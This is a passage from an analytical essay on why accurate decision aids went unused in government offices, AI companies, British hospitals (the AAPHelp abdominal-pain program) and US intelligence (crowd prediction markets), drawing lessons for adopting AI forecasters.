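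The UK government has published more about what its staff gained. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-licence pilot, partly by comparing users with non-users on a small set of timed tasks. Copilot users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

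The spreadsheet result is useful for anyone planning a pilot, because users satisfied with the email function might never suspect it. Still, both British studies looked at office tasks, and neither tested whether ministers received better advice or made better decisions.

Survey data from American employees also suggests wide use of AI with limited change. Gallup found in May 2026 that among employees whose organizations had adopted AI, two in three thought it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. The survey covered all kinds of employers, but a government office could similarly report that nearly all its analysts use a chatbot and still run its Monday meeting as before.

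### Why governments adopt slowly

In April 2025 Vaintrob gave five main reasons for slow AI adoption in the US government: too few technical staff, poor funding and purchasing procedures, old computer systems, weak incentives and burdensome legal duties. She expected most of these problems to persist and the gap with the private sector to widen. Gallup figures show that public employees have caught up with private-sector employees in simple use, which counts against her forecast, but later evidence on deeper use mostly supports it.

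The shortage of technical staff is the best documented of the five. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed about their difficulties described it. A team at the Department of Veterans Affairs lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing between vendors. Brookings counted 318 federal technical job postings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI roles between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. The America First Policy Institute brief puts the top salary for most federal staff at $195,200, far below pay at AI companies. Lower pay does not deter everyone, since a program announced in December 2025 to bring in 1,000 technologists for one or two years drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Such short terms would be a problem for an office using an AI forecaster, because the person who has learned how it fails might leave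 just before an important decision. But an office that buys a finished forecaster needs machine-learning engineers less than it needs someone who can write clear questions and track the accuracy of the forecasts.

Purchasing has improved unevenly. Popular chatbots now have government-wide agreements and a quicker security review, while an unusual tool from a small company may still face the two-year contract. This favours general assistants over specialized forecasters, regardless of which are more accurate. An office in a hurry might ask the chatbot it already has for a probability.

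There is less recent evidence on old computer systems. The shortage of classified computing affects only some agencies. Brookings mentions outdated infrastructure and poor data management as long-standing problems but does not measure how much delay they cause. A forecaster that uses public information can run in a browser, so old systems would slow it mainly when it needed the agency's own records.

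Weak incentives are harder to measure. In public organizations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with strong support from their managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. The support may have caused that difference, or managers may have encouraged AI mainly where it was already useful. In the public sector, 37% of employees said their organization had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector. An official who tries an AI forecaster still takes a personal risk, because it could fail in public, and may get little credit for mistakes it quietly prevents.

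Legal duties have grown since Vaintrob wrote, at least for language models. In 2025, officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy, such as data privacy rules, could obstruct the use of generative AI. That December, OMB added requirements that models be truthful and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon turned these into contract terms in 2026, including one that vendors answer a complaint about an output within 15 business days. The terms add work for small vendors. They could also help users, because the Pentagon can demand documents on how a vendor trained and tested its model, which might show analysts where to expect errors.

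Some legal requirements affect AI forecasters less than other epistemic tools. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval before it collects certain information from the public, and approval takes six to nine months. An agency that wanted to survey citizens about a public claim checker might have to wait for that approval, but an office testing a forecaster with its own analysts probably would not.

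All five causes therefore still applied in 2026, but chatbots spread anyway, largely because an employee could start using one without new equipment, much training or a formal program. Offices can't adopt a shared forecast that way. Vaintrob worries that a government that puts off this slower work may later rush it.

### AI companies

An AI company can skip most of the steps in the table because it already owns the model, its security staff know the system, and it has no 18-month budget cycle. Its employees also understand language models better than almost any civil servant does.

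Adoption inside these companies has been very fast where the work is technical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. These are all the companies' own measurements, and a share of merged code is weak evidence of how much the code was worth.

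Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. This is a modest use of epistemic AI, since the company relied on a model's judgement to measure how far AI had taken over its research, not to decide what to do about it. There appears to be no published account of a leading AI company consulting an AI's forecast or strategic advice in a decision about safety or release and recording how much weight it gave the answer. Managers may well ask a chatbot for such advice in private, but then outsiders can't tell whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it.

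A programmer who accepts AI-written code can test it within minutes and often undo the change if something breaks. She may do this hundreds of times a year and soon learns which tasks the model handles badly. A company, though, makes only a few major release decisions a year. If it delays a release by two months on an AI adviser's recommendation and nothing goes wrong afterwards, nobody knows whether the delay prevented an accident or merely cost two months of revenue.

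AI-written code also leaves the authority of an engineer's superiors unchanged, while AI advice on a release competes with the judgement of the executives who would have to ask for it. They may also have good reason to be cautious, because the company trained the AI and profits from the release. Outsiders would therefore give a favourable answer little weight, and perhaps people inside the company should too.

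AI companies could test an adviser sooner than a ministry could. They constantly evaluate new models, and before each evaluation they could ask a forecaster to predict the result. They could check many of these predictions within days or weeks, using data that only the company has. Staff who work with the model all day would also know something about how it behaves. A good record on these questions would justify relying on the forecaster to predict test results, but it would be weaker evidence that the forecaster can predict what happens after a release, when millions of people use the model in ways the tests did not cover.

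## Why hospitals were slow to use accurate diagnostic programs

Hospitals are a good place to see whether accurate programs get used, because doctors can learn quickly whether a diagnosis was right. A surgeon who operates for appendicitis learns within hours whether the patient had it, while a ministry may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. Doctors have also had diagnostic programs since the early 1970s. The best documented is AAPHelp, which Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds developed to help diagnose acute abdominal pain. Several British hospitals used it over two decades, and researchers recorded its accuracy and what happened to it.

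### How AAPHelp worked

Sudden abdominal pain can come from an inflamed appendix, which needs surgery, or from something that clears up by itself. De Dombal's group chose the problem because it was common, had few likely causes, and often led to an operation that revealed the cause.

A doctor examined the patient and filled in a paper form with set questions about the pain, medical history and physical signs. The group had already dropped questions that doctors interpreted differently (Hasman, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*). An assistant typed the answers into a computer, and the program returned a probability for each of seven diagnoses: appendicitis, diverticular disease, a perforated ulcer, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, and "non-specific" pain, which had no apparent cause. The first version ran on a 4.7-tonne machine and could take 20 minutes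 (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*).

The calculation used Bayes' rule. For a diagnosis D and findings s₁ to sₙ,

P(D | s₁, …, sₙ) ∝ P(D) × P(s₁ | D) × … × P(sₙ | D)

P(D) is the share of such patients who have the diagnosis, and P(s | D) is the share of patients with that diagnosis who show the finding. The program calculated this product for each of the seven diagnoses and scaled the results so they added up to 100%.

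An example with two of the diagnoses shows the arithmetic. In the group's first large test, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain. Suppose, using invented percentages, 75% of the appendicitis patients and 25% of the others have pain in the lower right abdomen, and 70% and 20% feel a sharper pain there when the doctor stops pressing. For a patient with both findings, appendicitis gets a weight of 85 × 0.75 × 0.70, or 44.6, and non-specific pain gets 149 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 7.5. The probability of appendicitis is 44.6 / (44.6 + 7.5), or 86%.

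Multiplying in this way assumes that, among patients with the same disease, one finding doesn't make another more or less likely. When findings tend to occur together, the program counts some of the evidence twice and gives its diagnosis too high a probability. The group took its percentages from the records of real patients. The program did significantly worse when the group used doctors' estimates instead.

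The group tested the program in 1971 on 304 patients in one surgical unit in Leeds and published the results the next year. The program used what the registrar, a middle-ranking surgeon, had recorded on first seeing the patient, and the surgical team did not see its output. Its leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the registrars and 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient, even though that doctor often came hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. Of its 25 errors, eight concerned patients whose condition was not among the seven diagnoses, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and two concerned patients for whom the doctors could not agree on what to enter.

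### The eight-hospital trial

Results from one unit with enthusiastic researchers are weak evidence about ordinary hospitals, so the group organized a much larger trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported on 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors in eight British hospitals. By then the program ran on desktop computers and used data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

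The first doctor to see a patient made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. Surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations, and the share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Adams and colleagues estimated that the National Health Service could save resources worth over £20 million a year. The hardware cost £2,500 per hospital.

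Most of these figures compare one period with an earlier one, so other changes might explain part of the improvement. Four of the hospitals also used a factorial design to measure what each part of the package contributed. They divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group had only the structured forms, one had the forms and the computer, one had the forms and feedback on its performance, and one had all three.

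Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the forms alone, and to 64.8% with the forms and the computer. Doctors who had the forms, the computer and feedback averaged at least 68% in every hospital. Wong and colleagues reported that forms with feedback came close to the full system.

The forms therefore account for 11 of the 19 percentage points that doctors gained with forms and the computer together. Wong and colleagues conclude that changes in how doctors worked mattered more than the computer's advice. In the original analysis, forms and computers contributed about equally. On either reading, a large part of the benefit came from the paper forms. They made doctors ask every patient the same questions, and they seem to have made doctors commit to a diagnosis. Before the trial, the first doctor recorded no diagnosis in 14% of cases, which counted as an error, and during the trial this fell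 to 2%.

A form does not always help. Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson (2015), in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, found that doctors' preliminary diagnoses at a Swedish hospital were right in 54% of 3,073 cases when it used a structured schedule from 1997 to 2000, compared with 58% the year before. The British doctors also knew that researchers were watching, and some saw their own results. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a hostile review of the research on these programs, accepted that patients did better after the system arrived, but gave much of the credit to the forms and feedback and recommended dropping the computer.

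A ministry that buys an AI forecaster could easily misread its own pilot in the same way. Its analysts would begin writing questions with clear answers and scoring their forecasts, and these habits might improve their forecasts even if they ignored the AI. To find out whether the AI helped, the ministry would need to compare them with analysts who adopt the same habits without the tool. It could also start building these habits now, without any tool.

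### Two districts out of seven

In 1987, the year after the trial's results appeared, seven health districts in the North Western Region of England introduced the program. Twelve months later, only two still used it in routine care. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports three main causes, based on interviews with the chief executives, the consultants responsible for the system and the clerical staff. Consultants did not support the program, junior doctors had a negative attitude to it, and there was too little clerical help.

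The eight trial hospitals had mostly avoided the first and last of these problems. Each had a project leader, usually a consultant surgeon, and several had a research assistant who helped when the doctors were busy. Even so, junior doctors consulted the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where the trial encouraged it. The assistants did it for them in about another 30%. An assistant cost a hospital an average of £3,000 a year, more than the computer. The North Western districts adopted the program without enough of this support, which is easy to overlook when a trial reports only accuracy and savings.

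Opinion surveys would not have predicted the slow adoption. After the trial, 76 doctors answered a questionnaire, and 94.3% of them wanted the system to be more widely available. Only four disapproved of it in principle, although 30.3% said it took too long when they were busy. Hasman puts the time at five minutes a patient on the desktop version, so a doctor who used it for 15 to 20 patients a day would spend 75 to 100 minutes on it. In the 1980s, the most junior doctor on the ward had to fit this typing into the working day, though language models may remove much of it.

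Doctors' overconfidence was another obstacle. Hasman describes a study of a different system, for treating fractures, in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. Doctors who feel that sure see no reason to spend five minutes checking with a program, so it cannot correct their mistakes. An official who has made up her mind about a sanctions policy may likewise see no reason to consult a forecaster.

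By 2006, the Leeds system was "scarcely used", according to *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006). The paper also cites a review of about a hundred randomized trials of computer systems that advise doctors, in which roughly a third of the systems failed to improve care. In those trials, doctors may not have opened the system, or its advice may have come too late or failed to convince them. Some doctors may have believed the advice but lacked the equipment or money to act on it, and others may already have been doing as well as anyone could. More accuracy helps mainly with doctors who were not convinced. Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers to start with the action they want the doctor to take, and to accept that a printed reminder may work better than a computer.

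### Accuracy at new sites and over time

Some of the reluctance looks more reasonable given later results, because the program rarely did as well as it had in Leeds in 1971. The doctors in these studies differed in seniority, so the last column of the table is a rough guide.

| Place | Cases | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Leeds unit, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
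| Eight British hospitals, 1986 report | 5,739 with program output and a known diagnosis | 68.2% | 65.3% (first doctor, with the system available, over all 12,662 cases) |
| Three Scottish hospitals, 1989 report | 6,962 | 48 to 59% | 65% |
| One Scottish centre over 15 years | Not stated | 78%, falling to 55% | Stable, and above 55% |

The three-hospital figures come from *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989). Sutton also tested an amended version of the program, which was 56 to 62% accurate, still below the doctors. He concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. An early test in Copenhagen had also found a large drop in accuracy.

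Bayes' rule helps explain why the program worked less well outside Leeds. In the example above, the 86% chance of appendicitis depends partly on how many patients with each condition reach the hospital. Suppose family doctors elsewhere refer many more mild cases, so that ten patients arrive with non-specific pain for every one with appendicitis. The same two findings now mean a 51% chance of appendicitis, but a program that uses the Leeds proportions will still print 86%. Hasman names differences in referral and in language as causes of the problem. If surgeons in one town write "tender" where those in another would write nothing, the percentages for each finding are wrong too, and Hasman thought the program could then become dangerous. The program also depended on the skill of whoever examined the patient. Registrars supplied the data in 1971, but more junior doctors did most of this work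 in the 1986 trial.

Retraining helped reduce the differences in accuracy between hospitals. Later versions used larger sets of patients from several countries, and their accuracy varied much less from site to site in international studies of more than 15,000 patients.

The decline at the Scottish centre is harder to interpret. The program at first outperformed all the doctors there, but after 15 years it was less accurate than the average resident. Wong and colleagues treat this as an early case of data drift, in which a model gets worse because patients, or the way doctors record them, change while the model stays the same. They also report an unpublished observation by a co-author, one of the original Leeds researchers, that doctors stopped entering the obvious cases over time.

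That habit could lower the score even if the program had not changed. Suppose half the patients are easy, with the program right about 95% of them, and half are hard, with the program right about 61%. Its overall accuracy is 78%. If doctors stop entering the easy patients, its accuracy drops to 61%. The 1986 trial gives some support to this explanation, since the program's accuracy rose from 68.2% to over 70% once the researchers added the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. Without a record of which cases the doctors left out, nobody can tell how much of the Scottish decline was real. An office that consults a forecaster only on its hardest questions will have the same difficulty interpreting the forecaster's track record, unless it also keeps asking some easy ones.

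### MYCIN and Meehl

Other accurate systems also went unused. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded evaluation of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged the program's prescriptions alongside those of human doctors without knowing which were which. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists 42.5 to 62.5% of the time. The test was small, and MYCIN's lead over the best of the five was two ratings out of 80, but it shows that the program could perform about as well as experts. MYCIN still never entered routine clinical use. A consultation could take half an hour of typing at a terminal that had no connection to the patient's records.

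The psychologist Paul Meehl noticed a similar gap between evidence and practice before hospitals had computers. His 1954 book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert judges a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the facts. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counted, of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending by prisoners. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the expert or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16%.

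Most clinicians carried on as before. Looking back in 1986, Meehl blamed several things, including ignorance of the evidence, fear of losing work and a feeling that formulas are dehumanizing. Later experiments tested whether people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Meehl thought that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, a formula might give a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight but leave out the most important fact, that he has just broken his leg. AAPHelp's bleeding ovarian cyst was a similar case. But experts who overrule a formula whenever a case feels special will usually become less accurate, because many of the cases that feel special are ordinary.

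### Good and bad reasons for reluctance

These cases support the third premise of the argument for early deployment, that a tool improves decisions only if people use it and trust it appropriately. Strong published test results did not bring AAPHelp or MYCIN into regular use, and half a century of comparisons did little to increase the use of statistical prediction. A good tournament record alone is also unlikely to get people to use an AI forecaster.

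Stubbornness alone does not explain why doctors ignored the program. A surgeon in a Scottish hospital who ignored it in the 1980s may well have been more accurate than it was, though she probably did not know that. Clyma and Lancaster list staffing and attitudes as the main reasons districts gave up on it, and poor accuracy is not among them. Doctors who reject a tool because it is slow will reject an accurate one as readily as an inaccurate one, and they could tell which they had only by scoring the program on local patients.

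The evidence on the fourth premise, that use and trust take a long time to build, is less favorable to early deployment. Sixteen years passed between the first Leeds test and the North Western trial, and by 2006 the program had almost disappeared. More lead time would not have helped a district with no consultant willing to defend the system and nobody to do the typing.

By starting early, de Dombal's group learned which questions doctors answered consistently and why one city's figures failed in another. It could hardly have learned either without trying the program on real patients. But hospitals that joined later received the desktop version and the 13-country data without having used the earlier version, which ran on a 4.7-tonne computer. For this kind of learning, a few institutions had to start early and publish what went wrong. The rest could wait for the results, though they would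 still have had to check the program on their own patients.

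## Why US intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts

Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies collected crowd forecasts that seem to have been fairly accurate and took analysts little effort to consult, yet analysts hardly ever cited them. AAPHelp, by contrast, took up doctors' time and at some hospitals was less accurate than they were. The crowd forecasts are a closer comparison for a ministry considering an AI forecaster, because they were about wars, weapons and foreign governments.

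### Prediction markets and prediction polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at $0.60, the traders as a group put the chance at about 60%. Anyone who thinks the chance is 80% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. In a prediction poll, each participant states a probability and a formula combines the answers, often giving more weight to people with better records.

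Polls are easier to take part in than prediction markets and seem no less accurate. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found polls at least as accurate as market prices. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, recommend polls to governments, partly because markets also reward people for timing their trades well.

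The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified network, for staff and contractors with top-secret clearance. The office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, set it up with IARPA, their research agency. Participants traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The Pentagon had cancelled a public market in 2003 amid controversy about betting on national security. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the classified market (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). That is an average of 44 each, though several hundred regulars took part far more often.

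IARPA also funded a competition to find the best way of running polls, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE), which ended in 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and recruited forecasters from the general public. It trained them to resist common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened before), put them in teams, and gave extra weight to the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

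Ciocca and colleagues report that the project beat the classified market by 25 to 30%. Their source is an interview with Tetlock, who had a stake in the result. The comparison is also weak evidence about how specialists perform on their own subjects, because people on the market could forecast whatever they liked.

### The dispute over accuracy

An analyst deciding whether to consult the market would want to know whether it was more accurate than her agency's own reports. This is hard to test because the reports rarely give numerical probabilities. An agency might write, for example, that it "cannot rule out" a clash between two militias.

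In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports written between 2012 and 2014. To compare the reports' accuracy with the market's, they turned each forecast into a question and posted it on the market. In an invented example that resembles the real ones, a warning of widespread fighting becomes a question about whether, before a set date, a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. Five experienced analysts who did not use the market served as readers, with one to four assigned to each question. Each reader first gave her own probability, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied, and finally updated her own.

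The market's probabilities were on average 30 percentage points away from the outcome, and those that readers took from the reports were 42 points away, counting an event that happened as 100% and one that did not as 0%. The market could draw on later news, because its questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If later news explained the market's lead, one would expect the lead to grow with the delay, but it was 17 points on questions posted within 35 days and only 2 points on those posted after more than 50. The market also stayed ahead when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events.

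Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often events happened. Of the events put at around 70%, only four of the market's 15 and eight of the reports' 24 happened. The market was more useful for ruling events out. Of the events it put at around 10%, 3% happened, compared with 21% of those the reports put at around 10%.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion, although he has urged agencies to score their forecasts. He objected that readers wrote down their own opinion just before estimating what the report implied, so the opinion probably influenced the estimate (the two had a correlation of 0.52). If it did, the reports' apparent accuracy would depend on who read them, and the five readers varied widely in skill.

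Mandel also found that the forecasts readers made alone were about as accurate as the market's. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Before seeing the report, the readers scored 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the market. After reading it, they scored 0.150, though that lead over the market could be due to chance.

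Mandel thought that even if the market really was more accurate than analysts, this would not prove the value of crowds. People on the market choose their questions and update when they like, while analysts are assigned topics and deadlines. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way. Some analysts would use the agencies' standard phrases and others numbers, which would show how much of any difference in accuracy came from the wording.

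Lehner and Stastny (2019) pointed out in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even if neither influences the other. If someone predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's predictions, the two lists will be similar because both have warm summers. To isolate the influence of opinion, they compared each reader's estimates with her own opinions (average correlation 0.43) and with other readers' opinions (0.26). They concluded that bias explained roughly 12% of the variation in the estimates.

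They also argued that the measurement should include misreadings, because a report informs people only through what they understand it to mean. Readers often understood the same report differently. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates of what the report implied were at least 50 points apart.

This answers the objection about bias reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why five people working alone did as well as the market. The evidence supports the view that the market was more accurate than the impression an official would get from a report, but it doesn't show that the agencies needed a crowd to do better. They might have gained as much by asking an experienced analyst to read the report and write down a number.

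The analysts' reports were useful for more than their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved her probability estimate away from the one she thought the report implied, and in 32 of those her estimate became more accurate. The report's explanation of what was driving events had apparently helped her even though she rejected its conclusion. An office that replaced its analysts' reports with a list of probabilities would lose these explanations.

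### The missing transition partner

Samotin and colleagues report that the market never got a "transition partner", an office that would take over a finished research project and make it part of routine work. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took on the market but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new systems rather than run mature ones. The funding ran out in 2020.

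One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its whole life, or one or two a year, and none of the others described heavier use. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in finished reports, although the Good Judgment Project's training material circulated among analysts.

Ciocca and colleagues describe the same problem across a series of US forecasting programs. Some advanced the science without a clear user in mind. Others fell into the "valley of death", defence officials' term for the gap between how mature a technology must be before buying offices will take it and how far research offices will fund it. Better forecasts are also harder to demonstrate than hardware such as a stealth aircraft.

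The agencies' 2007 standards for writing reports did not mention probabilities, so analysts had no obvious place to put the market's numbers during its first five years. A 2015 revision tied phrases to numerical ranges, but "likely" could mean anything from 55 to 80%. One interviewee also said that the market's output was hard to cite in the form that finished reports require.

### Why officials thought the forecasts went unused

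Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022, including regional analysts, ambassadors and a national security adviser. They took five possible barriers from earlier research and recorded which ones each person's answers supported. Most interviewees mentioned more than one.

| Barrier | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
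| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 56% | Decision-makers did not see what they would do differently because of a number |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Analysts and officials did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
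| Nontransparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

The market faced bureaucratic opposition partly because it threatened people's standing. It gave no extra weight to senior analysts, and a public record of forecasts would also show mistakes. Many people in the field also objected to the very idea of crowd forecasting. "Crowds produce riots. Experts produce wisdom," a former senior CIA analyst told the Los Angeles Times (2012).

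Some of the agencies' lack of interest was reasonable. One interviewee argued that most important decisions do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Suppose evacuating an embassy would do a tenth as much harm as an attack on a full one. Evacuation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, so both forecasts lead to the same decision. If evacuation would do 30% as much harm, only the higher forecast justifies it. A forecaster can't tell which situation an official is in without asking her.

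Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. One interviewee thought the tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* notes that forecasts by the public also add little when a decision depends on classified information.

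The market had scored so many forecasts that ignorance of its record is more surprising. One former analyst said he had no idea the forecasts were valuable and had assumed the participants were bored colleagues without real jobs. Stastny and Lehner published their comparison only in 2018, eight years after the market opened and two before it closed. Until then, an analyst who knew that the market scored its forecasts might not have known how their accuracy compared with that of her own agency's reports.

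The percentages in the table are rough. The researchers found their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, academic contacts and referrals, so the group probably liked crowd forecasting more than most intelligence staff do. Horowitz, one of the three researchers, had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. The counts for the top three barriers differ by only three people, which could easily be due to chance. The main interview question asked how to make future programs permanent, so the researchers often had to infer a cause from a proposed remedy.

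The 8% for nontransparency may be too low. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a forecast, most people wanted to know how the method worked. One interviewee said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, but the researchers discussed this under lack of interest rather than nontransparency. Ciocca and colleagues give more weight to explanation and say that senior officials are less likely to trust a forecast if they don't know the reasons for it, but they seem to have used the same interviews, so this is not independent support.

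### Ten years without an owner

The intelligence agencies had more than three times as long as the ministry in the earlier example, but they made almost no use of their market. Scored forecasts can accumulate for a decade without changing anything if nobody is responsible for showing them to decision-makers, analysts gain nothing by citing them, and officials don't ask for them.

This weakens the case for early deployment in one respect. The fifth premise is that part of the lead time can't be shortened later, but a government can appoint an owner in a day. Most of the interviewees who blamed lack of interest thought a single senior champion could fix this. One suggested that including crowd forecasts in the President's daily intelligence briefing would make other offices want to use them. If they are right, much of the delay came from waiting for a senior official to take an interest, and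 a government facing an AI crisis in 2029 might become interested very quickly. Another interviewee thought it usually takes a disaster like 9/11 to make the agencies look for other sources. The market never had a senior champion, so its history can't confirm these opinions.

A champion still can't produce a track record on demand. A minister who suddenly wants forecasts in 2029 would be better served by a system that has been answering similar questions since 2027. That is a reason to start recording the system's accuracy early, but the record has to stay current until someone wants it, and the intelligence agencies stopped adding to theirs in 2020. A ministry starting now should therefore first find an official who will run the system for several years and another who will say which decisions she needs help with. If it can't find either, buying the system early is unlikely to achieve much.

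The ministry could also require analysts to cite the crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it, a rule that 60% supported in the interviews. Opponents feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. Requiring analysts to explain disagreement fits appropriate reliance better than requiring them to follow the forecast, because they can still overrule a bad one. It also creates a record of when they were right to do so.

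### Later platforms and AI tools

The National Intelligence Council announced in 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again. A new program, INFER, opened a public forecasting site in February 2022, with two more sites for government staff due later that year. The University of Maryland ran it with the software company Cultivate Labs, building on an earlier Georgetown University platform. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which also funded the white paper by Ciocca and colleagues, provided seed money. On average, the people interviewed for that paper gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

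That period runs until about 2032, but INFER has already closed. It moved to the research organization RAND, which relaunched it in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND 2024). In May 2025 RAND still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on policy questions, but now keeps its website only as an archive. The Federation of American Scientists memo had named the initiative as one of two organizations that could build the intelligence agencies' next program. Several thousand people had taken part, so a shortage of forecasters was probably not the main problem.

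Britain's government launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use it to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (The Economist, *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, 2021). Unlike the American market, it collects probabilities directly, runs on an unclassified system and admits some allied officials. It also belongs to the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an institutional home of the kind the American market lacked. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), which arranged for forecasters on both platforms to answer the same questions on science and technology.

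Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar, a British platform, as a possible model, but their evidence is mostly participation numbers. The American market had about twice as many forecasters and still had almost no influence on reports. Judging Cosmic Bazaar would require knowing how often assessments cite its forecasts and whether ministers ask for them.

Automated forecasting in government is older than language models. Since 1994, the CIA has sponsored the Political Instability Task Force, which uses statistical models to forecast unrest and was still running in 2022. From 2008 to 2018, the Pentagon's research agency paid for an automated system to forecast international and domestic crises. The British government's work with Mantic is a more recent example.

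In 2023, IARPA also launched REASON, a program to develop AI that checks an analyst's reasoning. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, describes it as pointing analysts to evidence they have missed and comparing the strengths of rival explanations. An analyst could use such a tool on a draft without changing the report's format, persuading her readers to think in probabilities or exposing herself to a public score. That removes several of the barriers that crowd forecasts faced. But advice about an argument is much harder to score than a forecast is, so the agencies could adopt the tool quickly and still take years to find out whether it improves their judgement.

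## How organizations learn where a tool fails

An analyst can learn how often a tool is right from its overall record, but to rely on it appropriately, she also needs to know when it tends to be wrong. She learns this by repeatedly reading the tool's answer, deciding whether to follow it, finding out what happened, and revising her idea of when the tool errs. If an AI forecaster keeps missing the news that a parliament has postponed a vote, she starts checking the parliamentary calendar herself. Her office learns only when she tells someone and her discovery becomes a rule, such as requiring analysts to confirm the date of a vote before a forecast about it goes into the weekly memo.

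The loop can break at any of these points. If a government asks what a policy would do and then rejects the policy, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. The outcome of a forecast about 2030 comes too late to help with a decision in 2028. The analyst may miss an error, especially if the answer agrees with what she already thought. She may change jobs before telling anyone, or keep quiet because she followed the bad answer and fears blame. Or she may report the error in an office where nobody systematically collects such lessons, as at the four agencies GAO examined.

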